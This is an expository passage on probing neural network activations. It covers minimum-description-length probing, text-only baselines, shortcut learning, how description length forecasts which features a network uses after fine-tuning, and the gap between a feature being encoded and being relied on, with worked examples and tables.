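Two probes with the same final accuracy may need very different amounts of data to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this difference by measuring how few bits a sender, who has the activations and the labels, can use to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave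 that label, so it takes 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.07 bits for p = 0.95.

With K classes and S blocks, where tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on those labels, the description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. The next table works through an invented example with 16 labels and two classes. The brackets show the probability that the probe gives to each correct label.

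| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits, fast learner | Bits, slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Nothing | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 to 8 | Labels 1 to 4 | 1.29 (0.80) | 3.45 (0.55) |
| 9 to 16 | Labels 1 to 8 | 0.59 (0.95) | 4.12 (0.70) |
| Total | | 5.88 | 11.57 |

Sending all 16 labels without a probe would take 16 bits. The probe that learns slowly might eventually become just as accurate, but its description length would still include the extra bits from its early mistakes.

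Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without using its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

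In layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags need more than five times as many bits. With about 950,000 training labels, this comes to 0.10 bits per real tag and 0.54 per random tag. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, so selectivity is negative, but the real tags still need fewer bits.

Description length was also stable across ten probes of different sizes and depths, but accuracy was not. A different code, which directly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results (85 and 470 kilobits for layer 1). The total depends on the number of labels and how the researcher divides them into blocks, so it should only be compared with totals from the same data. The next section covers how researchers also use description length to predict which of several features a network will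 learn.

### Baselines without the activations

A probe might also score well because the label is easy to predict without the network. The simplest baseline always chooses the most common class. In Kazei's data that class is "wrong answer", so the baseline predicts "wrong" for every question and reaches 73.2% accuracy.

A text-only baseline is harder to beat. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes it as the same kind of classifier as the probe, trained on word counts instead of activations. On Kazei's questions, this baseline reached 82.0%, so word counts account for 8.8 of the 16.2 points by which the probe beat the majority class. One likely reason is that the model refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year.

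Kazei therefore counts only a probe's margin over the strongest of four baselines. One uses word counts, another uses measurements such as length and the year mentioned, and the other two add the topic and a human estimate of difficulty.

| What the probe predicts | Majority class | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
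| Whether the question is about events after the cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

On the 153 obscure questions, the probe beat the majority-class baseline by almost 14 points but did 2.5 points worse than simple measurements of the text. With so few questions, that 2.5-point difference is well within the noise. The refusal margin varied between models, from 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B to 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B.

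Other comparisons from 2026 show a similar range. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a classifier trained on word counts identified 54.6% of the emotions, and the best probe identified 63.6%. A probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, reached 54.5%, so the network's processing added about nine points. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user. A word-count classifier's AUC was within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's on a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model.

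The gap is larger for sentiment, where word order matters ("not bad" is positive). *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for a probe on activations and 0.83 for a text-only baseline that uses words and word pairs. It also shows that the baseline needs enough training data to be a fair comparison. For toxicity, the baseline's AUC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labels but 0.836 with 500.

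The baseline should also have access to all the text the model has processed. In *Why2Speak*, a classifier given the prompt predicted a model's decision to intervene almost as well as probes applied before the model reasoned, but much worse than probes applied afterwards. This shows that the decision became easier to decode during reasoning. However, the written reasoning may state the decision openly, and checking this requires a classifier with access to that text.

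The probes of McKenzie and colleagues passed a harder test on new kinds of data. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote the training messages, and a word-count classifier could label 88.9% of them correctly. Words such as "crisis" and "crucial" suggested high stakes, while "minor" and "delightful" suggested low stakes. The researchers then tested their attention probe and the best of several word-count classifiers on six other datasets, including medical notes and social media posts. The probe did clearly better, so it had learned more than the vocabulary of the training messages. GPT-4o also labelled the new datasets, though human reviewers agreed with about 87% of its labels.

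An untrained network is also a useful baseline, because it shows how much a probe can extract without anything learned in training. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but randomised the layers that add context. A linear probe on this network tagged 96.3% of the words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The effect of training was clearer on the random tags, where the probe got 75.7% right on the randomised network and 65.2% on the trained layer. Individual words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so the probe must have used other information there to do equally well on the real tags.

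### Passing every test with the wrong property

None of these corrections can establish whether a probe detects the property it is named after or something correlated with it. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "waterbird" to a network's activations on the 1,000 bird photographs from the first section. A probe that detected only the background would be right 95% of the time, even on held-out photographs, and could beat a baseline trained on the raw pixels. If the background is easy to decode, the description length would also be short, so this measure can favour a shortcut over the intended feature.

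Kazei's refusal probe may be a real example. Nearly all of the model's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei passed the probe's weights through the model's own output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The probe may therefore detect that the model is about to begin with "as", rather than any sign that it lacks the answer. It would beat the text-only baselines either way, because the first word of the response does not appear in the question.

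## Which of several predictive features does a network take?

When several features predict the label, a network tends to rely on the ones that are easiest to extract, even if another feature predicts the label better. Probing a pretrained model for each feature can therefore help predict which ones it will use after fine-tuning. Which features a network uses also depends on its type, the amount of data and the number of conflicting examples.

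### Predictivity and availability

Predictivity is how well a feature predicts the label in the training data. When the feature and the label are each either positive or negative, Hermann and colleagues define it as the probability that they have the same sign. The background in the bird photographs has a predictivity of 0.95.

Availability, or how easily a learner can extract a feature, has no agreed formula. Hermann and colleagues make a feature more available by giving it larger values or repeating it across the input, and less available by passing it through random nonlinear functions. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists other proposed measures, including how well a linear probe can decode the feature before training.

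A small regression shows how availability can outweigh predictivity. Let the intended feature c be +1 or −1 equally often, and let the label y equal c, so that c predicts it perfectly. A shortcut s, also +1 or −1, agrees with c on 90% of examples, which gives a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The model receives two inputs, c and a·s, where a sets the scale of the shortcut. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

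average of (w₁c + w₂as − y)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

With λ = 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives

2w₁ + 0.8a·w₂ = 1

0.8a·w₁ + (a² + 1)w₂ = 0.8a

Solving these equations gives the contribution of each feature to the score:

from c: w₁ = (1 + 0.36a²) / (2 + 1.36a²)

from s: a·w₂ = 0.8a² / (2 + 1.36a²)

| Scale of the shortcut, a | Contribution of c | Contribution of s | Score when c = +1 and s = −1 | Accuracy |
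|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | +0.17 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.10 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.21 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.31 | 90% |

Once a exceeds about 1.51, the model misclassifies every conflicting example, even though c is an input and predicts the label perfectly. This happens because the penalty depends on the size of the weights, and the shortcut needs a smaller weight than c to contribute the same amount to the score. To contribute 0.3, c needs a weight of 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the penalty, while the shortcut with a = 3 needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. Without a penalty, the best weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 for any a, because c alone gives zero error. With a = 3, the shortcut contributes more to the score than c only when λ is above 0.52.

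Standardising the inputs would set a to 1 here, but it would not help if the shortcut appeared in several columns, because nine identical copies of s have the same effect on ridge regression as one copy with a = 3. Something similar may happen in photographs, where the background usually covers more pixels than the bird.

### Penalties, simplicity and random features

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) extend this analysis to inputs with many dimensions. Half of the numbers in each input describe the intended feature and half describe the shortcut. The label is a weighted sum of the intended numbers plus random noise. To measure the shortcut's influence, they replace the intended half of each input with one drawn independently and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which can then come only from the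 shortcut. In the example above, this covariance is 0.8 times the contribution of s, or 0.19 at a = 1 and 0.40 at a = 3.

Without a penalty, the covariance is zero on average over the label noise, provided the data determine a unique solution. This requires at least as many examples as input numbers. With a penalty, it approaches the value that the hand calculation would give if λ were replaced by a larger number τ, which solves

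1 − λ/τ = (1/n) · trace of (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ

Here n is the number of examples and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. As n grows relative to the number of inputs, τ approaches λ.

Bombari and Mondelli also derive an upper limit on the shortcut's influence. The limit rises with the largest eigenvalue of the shortcut's covariance matrix, which is the variance along its most variable direction. They count a shortcut as simpler when this eigenvalue is larger. A blue background is simple in this sense because its pixels tend to vary together, so most of their variation lies along one direction. When they spread the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs more evenly over many directions, the background's influence fell. The limit also rises when knowing the intended feature leaves little uncertainty about the shortcut.

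A very large penalty drives the covariance to zero only because it shrinks every output. In the ridge example with a = 3 and λ = 100, the covariance is 0.05, but the contribution of s is still about seven times that of c. A classifier that uses the sign of the score would therefore still follow the shortcut on every conflicting example.

Choosing the penalty λ by its test loss doesn't solve the problem either. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and some conditions on the inputs, the penalty with the lowest loss on data from the same source as the training data lies in a range where the shortcut has a positive influence that grows with the penalty. A penalty reduces the damage from label noise, and the shortcut helps predict the label as long as the data come from that source. Tuning λ on ordinary validation data, as researchers do for probes, can therefore favour some reliance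 on the shortcut.

The random features from the first section are a step closer to neural networks. They have the form φ(x) = σ(Vx), where V is a fixed matrix of random numbers and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. For inputs with D numbers and a model with p random features, Bombari and Mondelli show that the predictions approach those of ridge regression on the raw inputs, with the penalty

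λ′ = (D/n)·r + (D/p)·λ/m

where m measures the linear part of σ and r is the size of its nonlinear part relative to the linear one. The result requires p to grow faster than n, and D to grow in proportion to n. Adding random features makes the second term vanish but leaves the first, so the model behaves like a penalised linear one even when λ = 0.

The extra penalty comes from the nonlinear part of σ. The ridge solution depends on the inner product of the feature vectors for each pair of examples. When the inputs have many dimensions, the nonlinear parts of two different examples' features are almost unrelated, so they add almost nothing to the inner product. But they add the same positive amount to each example's inner product with itself, as a ridge penalty does.

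In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, λ′ was about 0.05 for tanh and 0.005 for a nearly linear σ. With λ = 0, the shortcut influenced the tanh model but had almost no effect on the nearly linear one. Bombari and Mondelli found that a trained two-layer network also kept using shortcuts with little or no penalty, although the theorem does not cover networks that train their first layer.

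Under the theorem's conditions, a random-feature model behaves like a linear one, so an audit that uses it will miss a rule such as "a hashtag or a link but not both". With only a few surface features and many examples, those conditions don't hold, and random features can capture such a rule.

### What does a hidden layer change?

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately in artificial data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. Each value comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +μ or −μ, depending on the label. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. The input is a list of 100 numbers, formed by multiplying each value by its own amplification and random direction, then adding the results.

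Some use of the shortcut can be optimal here, because neither value determines the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of the two values and measured how closely their decisions followed each value. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's.

Networks without a nonlinear function were nearly unbiased. One hidden layer with either tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, was enough to produce a bias. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased.

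The preference in the ridge example came from the penalty, so it is consistent with the nearly unbiased linear networks. For very wide two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues prove that linear ones have no availability bias by their measure, whereas ReLU networks are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. A ReLU network would therefore be more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to an intended feature with 0.9 once the shortcut's amplification was more than about 1.24 times as large. The proof relies on an approximation of the ReLU network and assumes little variation within each class. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

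The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the values of the two features. When the areas of the shapes gave the shortcut a relative availability of four, the network favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, they fixed the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. The networks responded to the background much more than the best classifier would. Enlarging the bird and removing patches or colour from the background each improved accuracy on examples where the bird and background conflicted.

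### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one example changes a network's output on another. Let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers showing how much the output for input x changes when each of the network's weights increases slightly. The kernel is the product of these lists for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

If the kernel K is large, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x. For a linear model, ∇f(x) is x, so the kernel is x·x′. In general, the kernel changes as the weights change, but stays almost constant in extremely wide networks.

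An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that the kernel only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. With squared-error loss and a constant kernel, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is now the eigenvalue instead of the penalty. Training therefore reduces the error fastest along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

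The regression example applies this to a shortcut. With a = 3, the two eigenvalues are 9.66 and 0.34. The leading eigenfunction is a weighted sum of c and s, with a weight on s almost eleven times the weight on c. The table shows gradient descent without a penalty, starting from zero weights. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient of half the average squared error from the weights.

| Training steps | Contribution of c | Contribution of s |
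|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The model misclassifies every conflicting example for the first 15 steps, so stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty. This fits the Waterbirds results in the first section, where worst-group accuracy was much lower with early stopping.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) apply this idea to data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They prove that, in linear networks, directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if the cluster averages are about equally far from zero. The network therefore learns these directions first. Most examples in a biased dataset contain the shortcut, so the clusters with the shortcut are the larger ones.

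The imbalance can persist after training. Suppose the cluster averages are orthogonal unit vectors and every cluster has variance v in each direction. The final weight on a cluster that contains a share π of the examples is then π/(v + π) in absolute value. For shares of 0.475 and 0.025, as in the bird photographs, the weights are 0.32 and 0.02 when v = 1, but 0.98 and 0.71 when v = 0.01. Cluster size therefore matters much more when the examples within each cluster vary widely.

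Training tends to maximise the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. This tendency cannot be the only cause of shortcuts, although earlier researchers considered it the main one. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on the size of the outputs, which prevents margin maximisation, gives linear networks the same boundary as squared-error training, and this boundary still depends on cluster size.

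To measure availability in other networks, Lim and colleagues calculate how well a labelling of the training examples aligns with the leading eigenfunctions. If g is the list of labels and K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples, the measure is

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the regression example with a = 3, the availability is 0.70 for c and almost 1 for s. With a = 1, both have the same availability.

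On Waterbirds and celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels in a pretrained ResNet-18. Lim and colleagues had chosen these shortcut labels by hand to match the network's predictions, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made before training would be. In a more controlled test on handwritten digits, they added a patch that correlated with the label, and the patch's availability rose as they enlarged it.

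The theory covers only linear networks and simple clusters, and its results about learning speed also assume infinite width. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the data. A large eigenvalue also does not guarantee a large influence after training, because moving a cluster's average farther from zero can raise its eigenvalue while lowering its final weight.

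### Forecasting the choice before fine-tuning

Probes can decode many linguistic features from pretrained language models, yet the same models often use cruder shortcuts after fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tests whether two factors explain this. They are extractability, which is how easily a probe can decode a feature after pretraining, and evidence, which is measured by the share of fine-tuning examples in which the shortcut appears without the intended feature. The paper found that models relied on more extractable features, even when those features were less predictive, unless the fine-tuning data contained enough evidence against them.

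Description length, the number of bits a probe needs to transmit a feature's labels, measures how easy the feature is to extract. Researchers divide the shortcut's description length by the intended feature's. A ratio below 1 means that the shortcut is easier to extract, so the model is likely to use it. This prediction needs no fine-tuning, but it depends on knowing both features in advance.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the ratio also works for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text and receives a score for it. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the openings of film reviews. If an opening contained the intended feature, the model earned a high reward for continuing with positive sentiment. Otherwise, it earned a high reward for continuing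 with negative sentiment. The table shows the six pairs of features.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Description length, shortcut | Description length, intended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| The word "film" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, second if both appear | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
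| Dollar sign, first if both appear | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

In one set of runs, the two features always appeared together or not at all during training, so the reward gave no information about which one mattered. Cruz and colleagues then tested the model on openings with only one of the features. The average reward rose with the ratio, as the extractability hypothesis predicts. The first and last tasks in the table use the same two features with their roles reversed, so the choice of features alone cannot explain the result.

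The model also needed more evidence against the shortcut, in the form of training openings that contained only the shortcut, when the intended feature was harder to extract. The models with the most extractable intended features earned a high reward on such openings without training on any. Shortcut-only openings had to make up 1% of the training data in the "film" task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in the task with the even number of spaces.

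The 50% figure probably overstates what the model learned. Negative sentiment is the right response to an opening that contains only the shortcut, so a model that always writes negative text will score well there. In the same task, the reward fell sharply on openings with both features, where the right response is positive. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat the intended feature as always absent. On openings with only the intended feature, more evidence clearly helped only in the task with ratings.

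Cruz and colleagues found similar results with a larger GPT-2 and on a second set of tasks about toxic text. They excluded runs in which the model did poorly on openings with neither feature. Their main comparison has only six tasks. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that the method also does not extend easily to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

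### How the amount of data changes the choice

The ratio of description lengths does not depend on how many examples the network will train on, but the feature it uses may. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on every example. With N examples, the total is

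fixed cost + N × cost per example

As an invented example, suppose that the shortcut rule takes 200 bits to describe, and that the intended rule takes 2,000 and predicts every label perfectly. If the shortcut is right on 90% of examples, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the shortcut gives the shorter total until there are about 3,800 examples (1,800/0.47). If it is right on 99%, correcting its errors takes about 0.08 bits per example, and the shortcut gives the shorter total until there are about 22,300 examples.

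Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with the digit's colour as a simple but unreliable cue. They estimated the description length of each rule by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They then trained other networks on the full task with datasets of different sizes. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to the digit's shape when trained on more. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all versions of the task.

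More data can lead a network away from the intended feature. In some versions, the images also had watermarks, which a network could use to predict the label well only if it had memorised many patterns. The networks used the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks as the dataset grew. These switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones because each of its rules uses a single kind of feature.

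The theory also assumes that training finds the rule with the shortest description, but finding that rule may take too long in practice. Paren used features based on parity, where the answer depends on whether a hidden selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Adding bits makes the feature less available without changing its predictivity. Paren trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a perfectly predictive 18-bit feature for a fixed number of steps. Test accuracy was 75.7% with 8,000 training examples but 50.1% with 80,000. Accuracy on the larger training set was 50.6%, so the transformer had not learned the training data either. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer reached 100% on both the training and test data with 80,000 examples.

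The transformer handled features that were sometimes wrong better than a plain fully connected network did, but it had more trouble with features that spanned many bits. Paren also trained both networks on five weak features, each right 60% of the time, and one perfect feature. With 8,000 examples, both reached about 99.9% training accuracy but struggled to use the perfect feature once it spanned enough bits. When Paren supplied new examples at every step, the fully connected network improved and the transformer often did worse. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

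### Feature strength in language models

In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish code from English prose. The model could do this by detecting either the language or the presence of code. On Spanish prose and English code, where the two cues conflict, it classified by language.

The researchers repeated the test on 663 pairings of 37 features, including tone, capital letters, medical topics and lying. A single number for each feature, its strength, predicted most outcomes. The difference between two features' strengths estimates how strongly the model will favour one over the other on conflicting examples, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. When the researchers left a pairing out while estimating the strengths, they still correctly predicted which feature the model would favour 92.4% of the time. Language was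 among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

A feature's strength depends on the training method as well as the feature itself. Linear probes fitted to the same model's activations ranked the features differently from fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.63. For probes, strength closely followed the size of the average difference that a feature made to the activations, which plays a role similar to the scale a in the ridge example. Strength followed this difference less closely for fine-tuning. Telling the model which feature to classify by usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards that feature but barely affected the probe.

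An AI system ran most of the experiments under human direction, and the researcher who wrote up the results thought it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions was wrong. The ranking is also less reliable when more than two features compete, and it only partly held with six.

Adding conflicting examples to the training data made the classifiers rely more on the weaker feature, and the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data. The compression account implies something similar. In the invented example above, the switch comes after about 380 conflicting examples when the shortcut is right 90% of the time and after about 220 when it is right 99% of the time, although the second dataset is almost six times as large.

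## Does finding a feature in the activations show that the model relies on it?

Finding a feature in a network's activations does not show that the network relies on it. The probe may be detecting the label or another concept correlated with the feature, and even when the activations do contain the feature, the network may not use it. Two measures from 2026 are meant to give better evidence of reliance without changing the input or the activations. ICON divides the variation in a layer among all the candidate concepts at once, which greatly reduces false alarms but can miss a shortcut that is strongly correlated with the label. CDRE compares the directions of two probes, and it gave a misleading result for one of the three shortcuts its author tested it on.

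### From a probe's score to reliance

Let s be a suspected shortcut, such as a water background. The argument from a successful probe to reliance has four steps:

1. A probe predicts s from the activations on held-out examples of the audit set.
2. The activations therefore contain information about s itself, and not only about things correlated with s.
3. A network uses the information that its activations contain.
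4. The output would therefore change if s changed and everything else stayed the same.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 if s is correlated with the label in the audit set. Suppose s and the label y each take two equally common values and agree on 90% of the audit examples. A probe that detects only y will predict s with 90% accuracy and an AUC of 0.90, even if the activations hold no other information about s. This can easily happen in practice, because training pushes the network to compute y. If the network gets the label right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of s, its final answer alone predicts s with 86% accuracy.

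Held-out examples and a text-only baseline may not expose this problem, as with the "waterbird" probe that detected only the background. A better baseline is given the true label. It reaches 90% here, so only a score above 90% is evidence that the activations contain anything about s beyond the label. The conflicting examples also help, because a probe that detects only the label gets all of them wrong.

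Correlations between concepts cause the same problem. If a network relies on a patient's sex, a probe for income may do well only because income and sex are correlated in the audit set.

### Features that a network encodes but does not need

Step 3 is false in general. Suppose y and s are each +1 or −1, and a network's last hidden layer has two activations:

h₁ = y + s and h₂ = y − s

If the output is h₁ + h₂, it equals 2y, and changing s never affects it. But h₁ − h₂ equals 2s, so a linear probe can recover s perfectly.

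Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task does not need. The task was natural language inference. To make the tense of the main verb useless for the task, they kept only the training examples whose premise and hypothesis were both in the past tense. They trained one set of networks on these examples and another on an equally large random sample of the full dataset, then froze the networks and fitted probes for tense on ordinary sentences. They did the same for subject number and object number (singular or plural).

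The table gives the probes' accuracies for one type of network, which averages its activations over the words of a sentence. Chance accuracy is 50%. In the last two columns, the networks learned their word representations from scratch instead of starting from pretrained ones.

| Property | Pretrained words, property varied | Pretrained words, property fixed | From scratch, property varied | From scratch, property fixed |
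|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Keeping the property fixed during training made almost no difference. Much of what the probes found came from the pretrained word representations, but the networks trained from scratch also encoded all three properties. The words that signal each property differed between the probe's training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

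Ravichander and colleagues tested networks on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller hidden layers. A network with spare capacity may keep information that the task doesn't require.

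These probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones. The experiment also doesn't measure reliance directly. A network trained only on the past tense might still change its answer when given a present-tense sentence, and the networks trained on varied sentences may not have used tense either. But the results do show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the training task required the property.

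### Race in chest X-rays

The distinction matters in practice in medicine. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. They also froze a network trained to detect disease and fitted a new output layer to predict race. Because this worked, they concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their diagnoses.

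Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, objected that the test cannot tell apart two situations. In one, race and disease share the same activations but use different weights, as y and s do in the example above. In the other, the two predictions are tied together and the network cannot make one without the other. The test succeeds in both cases. They therefore call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses race, and compare it to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. (For a linear probe, even the sensitivity is less than perfect, because a network could use a feature that it encodes nonlinearly.)

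*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that medical imaging models whose activations better predicted a demographic attribute also tended to have larger performance gaps between groups. The reported correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82, depending on the disease and the attribute. A probe can therefore help identify which models to examine more closely. But a correlation across models does not show that the encoding causes the gaps, and the paper cautions that a model may not use the demographic information it encodes.

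A smaller comparison did not show such a clear pattern. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained diagnostic networks on X-rays processed in different ways, then tested them on X-rays from another source. Masking everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for decoding race from 0.623 to 0.566, the largest drop of any method. Yet the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.079 with masking and 0.078 without it. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs left race easier to decode (0.593) than masking did, but the difference between groups was smaller (0.068). The paper gives no margin of error for these differences, so they may be partly noise.

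### ICON: measuring all the concepts together

Probing for each concept separately cannot show which of several correlated concepts a layer reflects. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the label. ICON stands for "Independent Canonical Concepts".

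The method starts with two tables that have one row per audit example. H holds the activations of one layer, and C holds the values of all the concepts plus the label. Each column is standardised. The next step is partial least squares, which looks for a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as much as possible. In symbols, it finds the lists of weights u and v that maximise

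Cov(Hu, Cv), with ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ = 1

This gives each example a pair of scores, one from the activations and one from the concepts. The method then subtracts from each table the part that its own score explains and repeats the search on the remainder. It stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The activation scores from different pairs are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added without double counting.

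Each concept score usually mixes several concepts, so the method still has to divide the credit. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts and the label by the squares of their weights in v. It then adds them one at a time, in that order, to a regression that predicts the activation score. Each variable receives credit only for the variance that it explains in addition to those before it. The importance of variable k is

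importance of k = Σ ‖γᵢ‖² · (extra variance explained by k in pair i) / Var(H)

where γᵢ contains the strength with which each activation follows the score of pair i, and the sum runs over all pairs. The importances and an unexplained share add up to 1 at every layer, which makes it possible to follow a concept from the early layers to the output.

The order in which concepts enter the regression matters a great deal when they are correlated. Suppose a model's output exactly equals the label and the model ignores a microscope artifact, but the artifact has a correlation of 0.9 with the label in the audit set. The table shows the share of the output's variance (R²) that four ways of dividing the credit would give to the label and to the artifact.

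| Way of dividing the credit | Label | Microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable alone (marginal R²) | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| Each variable added last (partial R²) | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley R²) | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Strongest variable first (ICON) | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A linear probe that predicts the microscope from this output would also have an R² of 0.81. ICON gives the right answer because the label is the stronger variable and goes first.

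The same rule can hide a shortcut. Suppose the output is instead 0.6 times the label plus 0.4 times the microscope, so the model relies on both. If the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the audit set, ICON credits the label first with 97% of the variance, leaving 3% for the microscope. If they were uncorrelated, the microscope would receive 31%. ICON therefore raises fewer false alarms but misses some shortcuts, and it is most likely to miss them when the audit set is badly unbalanced.

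### Tests of ICON

Rane and colleagues first used artificial images of coloured shapes, for which they could calculate the true importance of each concept. They defined 100 concepts, of which two affected both the image and the label, 13 affected only the image, and 85 had no effect on the image. But 60 of those 85 were correlated with concepts that did affect it. The researchers trained 90 networks, covering six versions of the data, five layer sizes and three random starting points, and audited each one with 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

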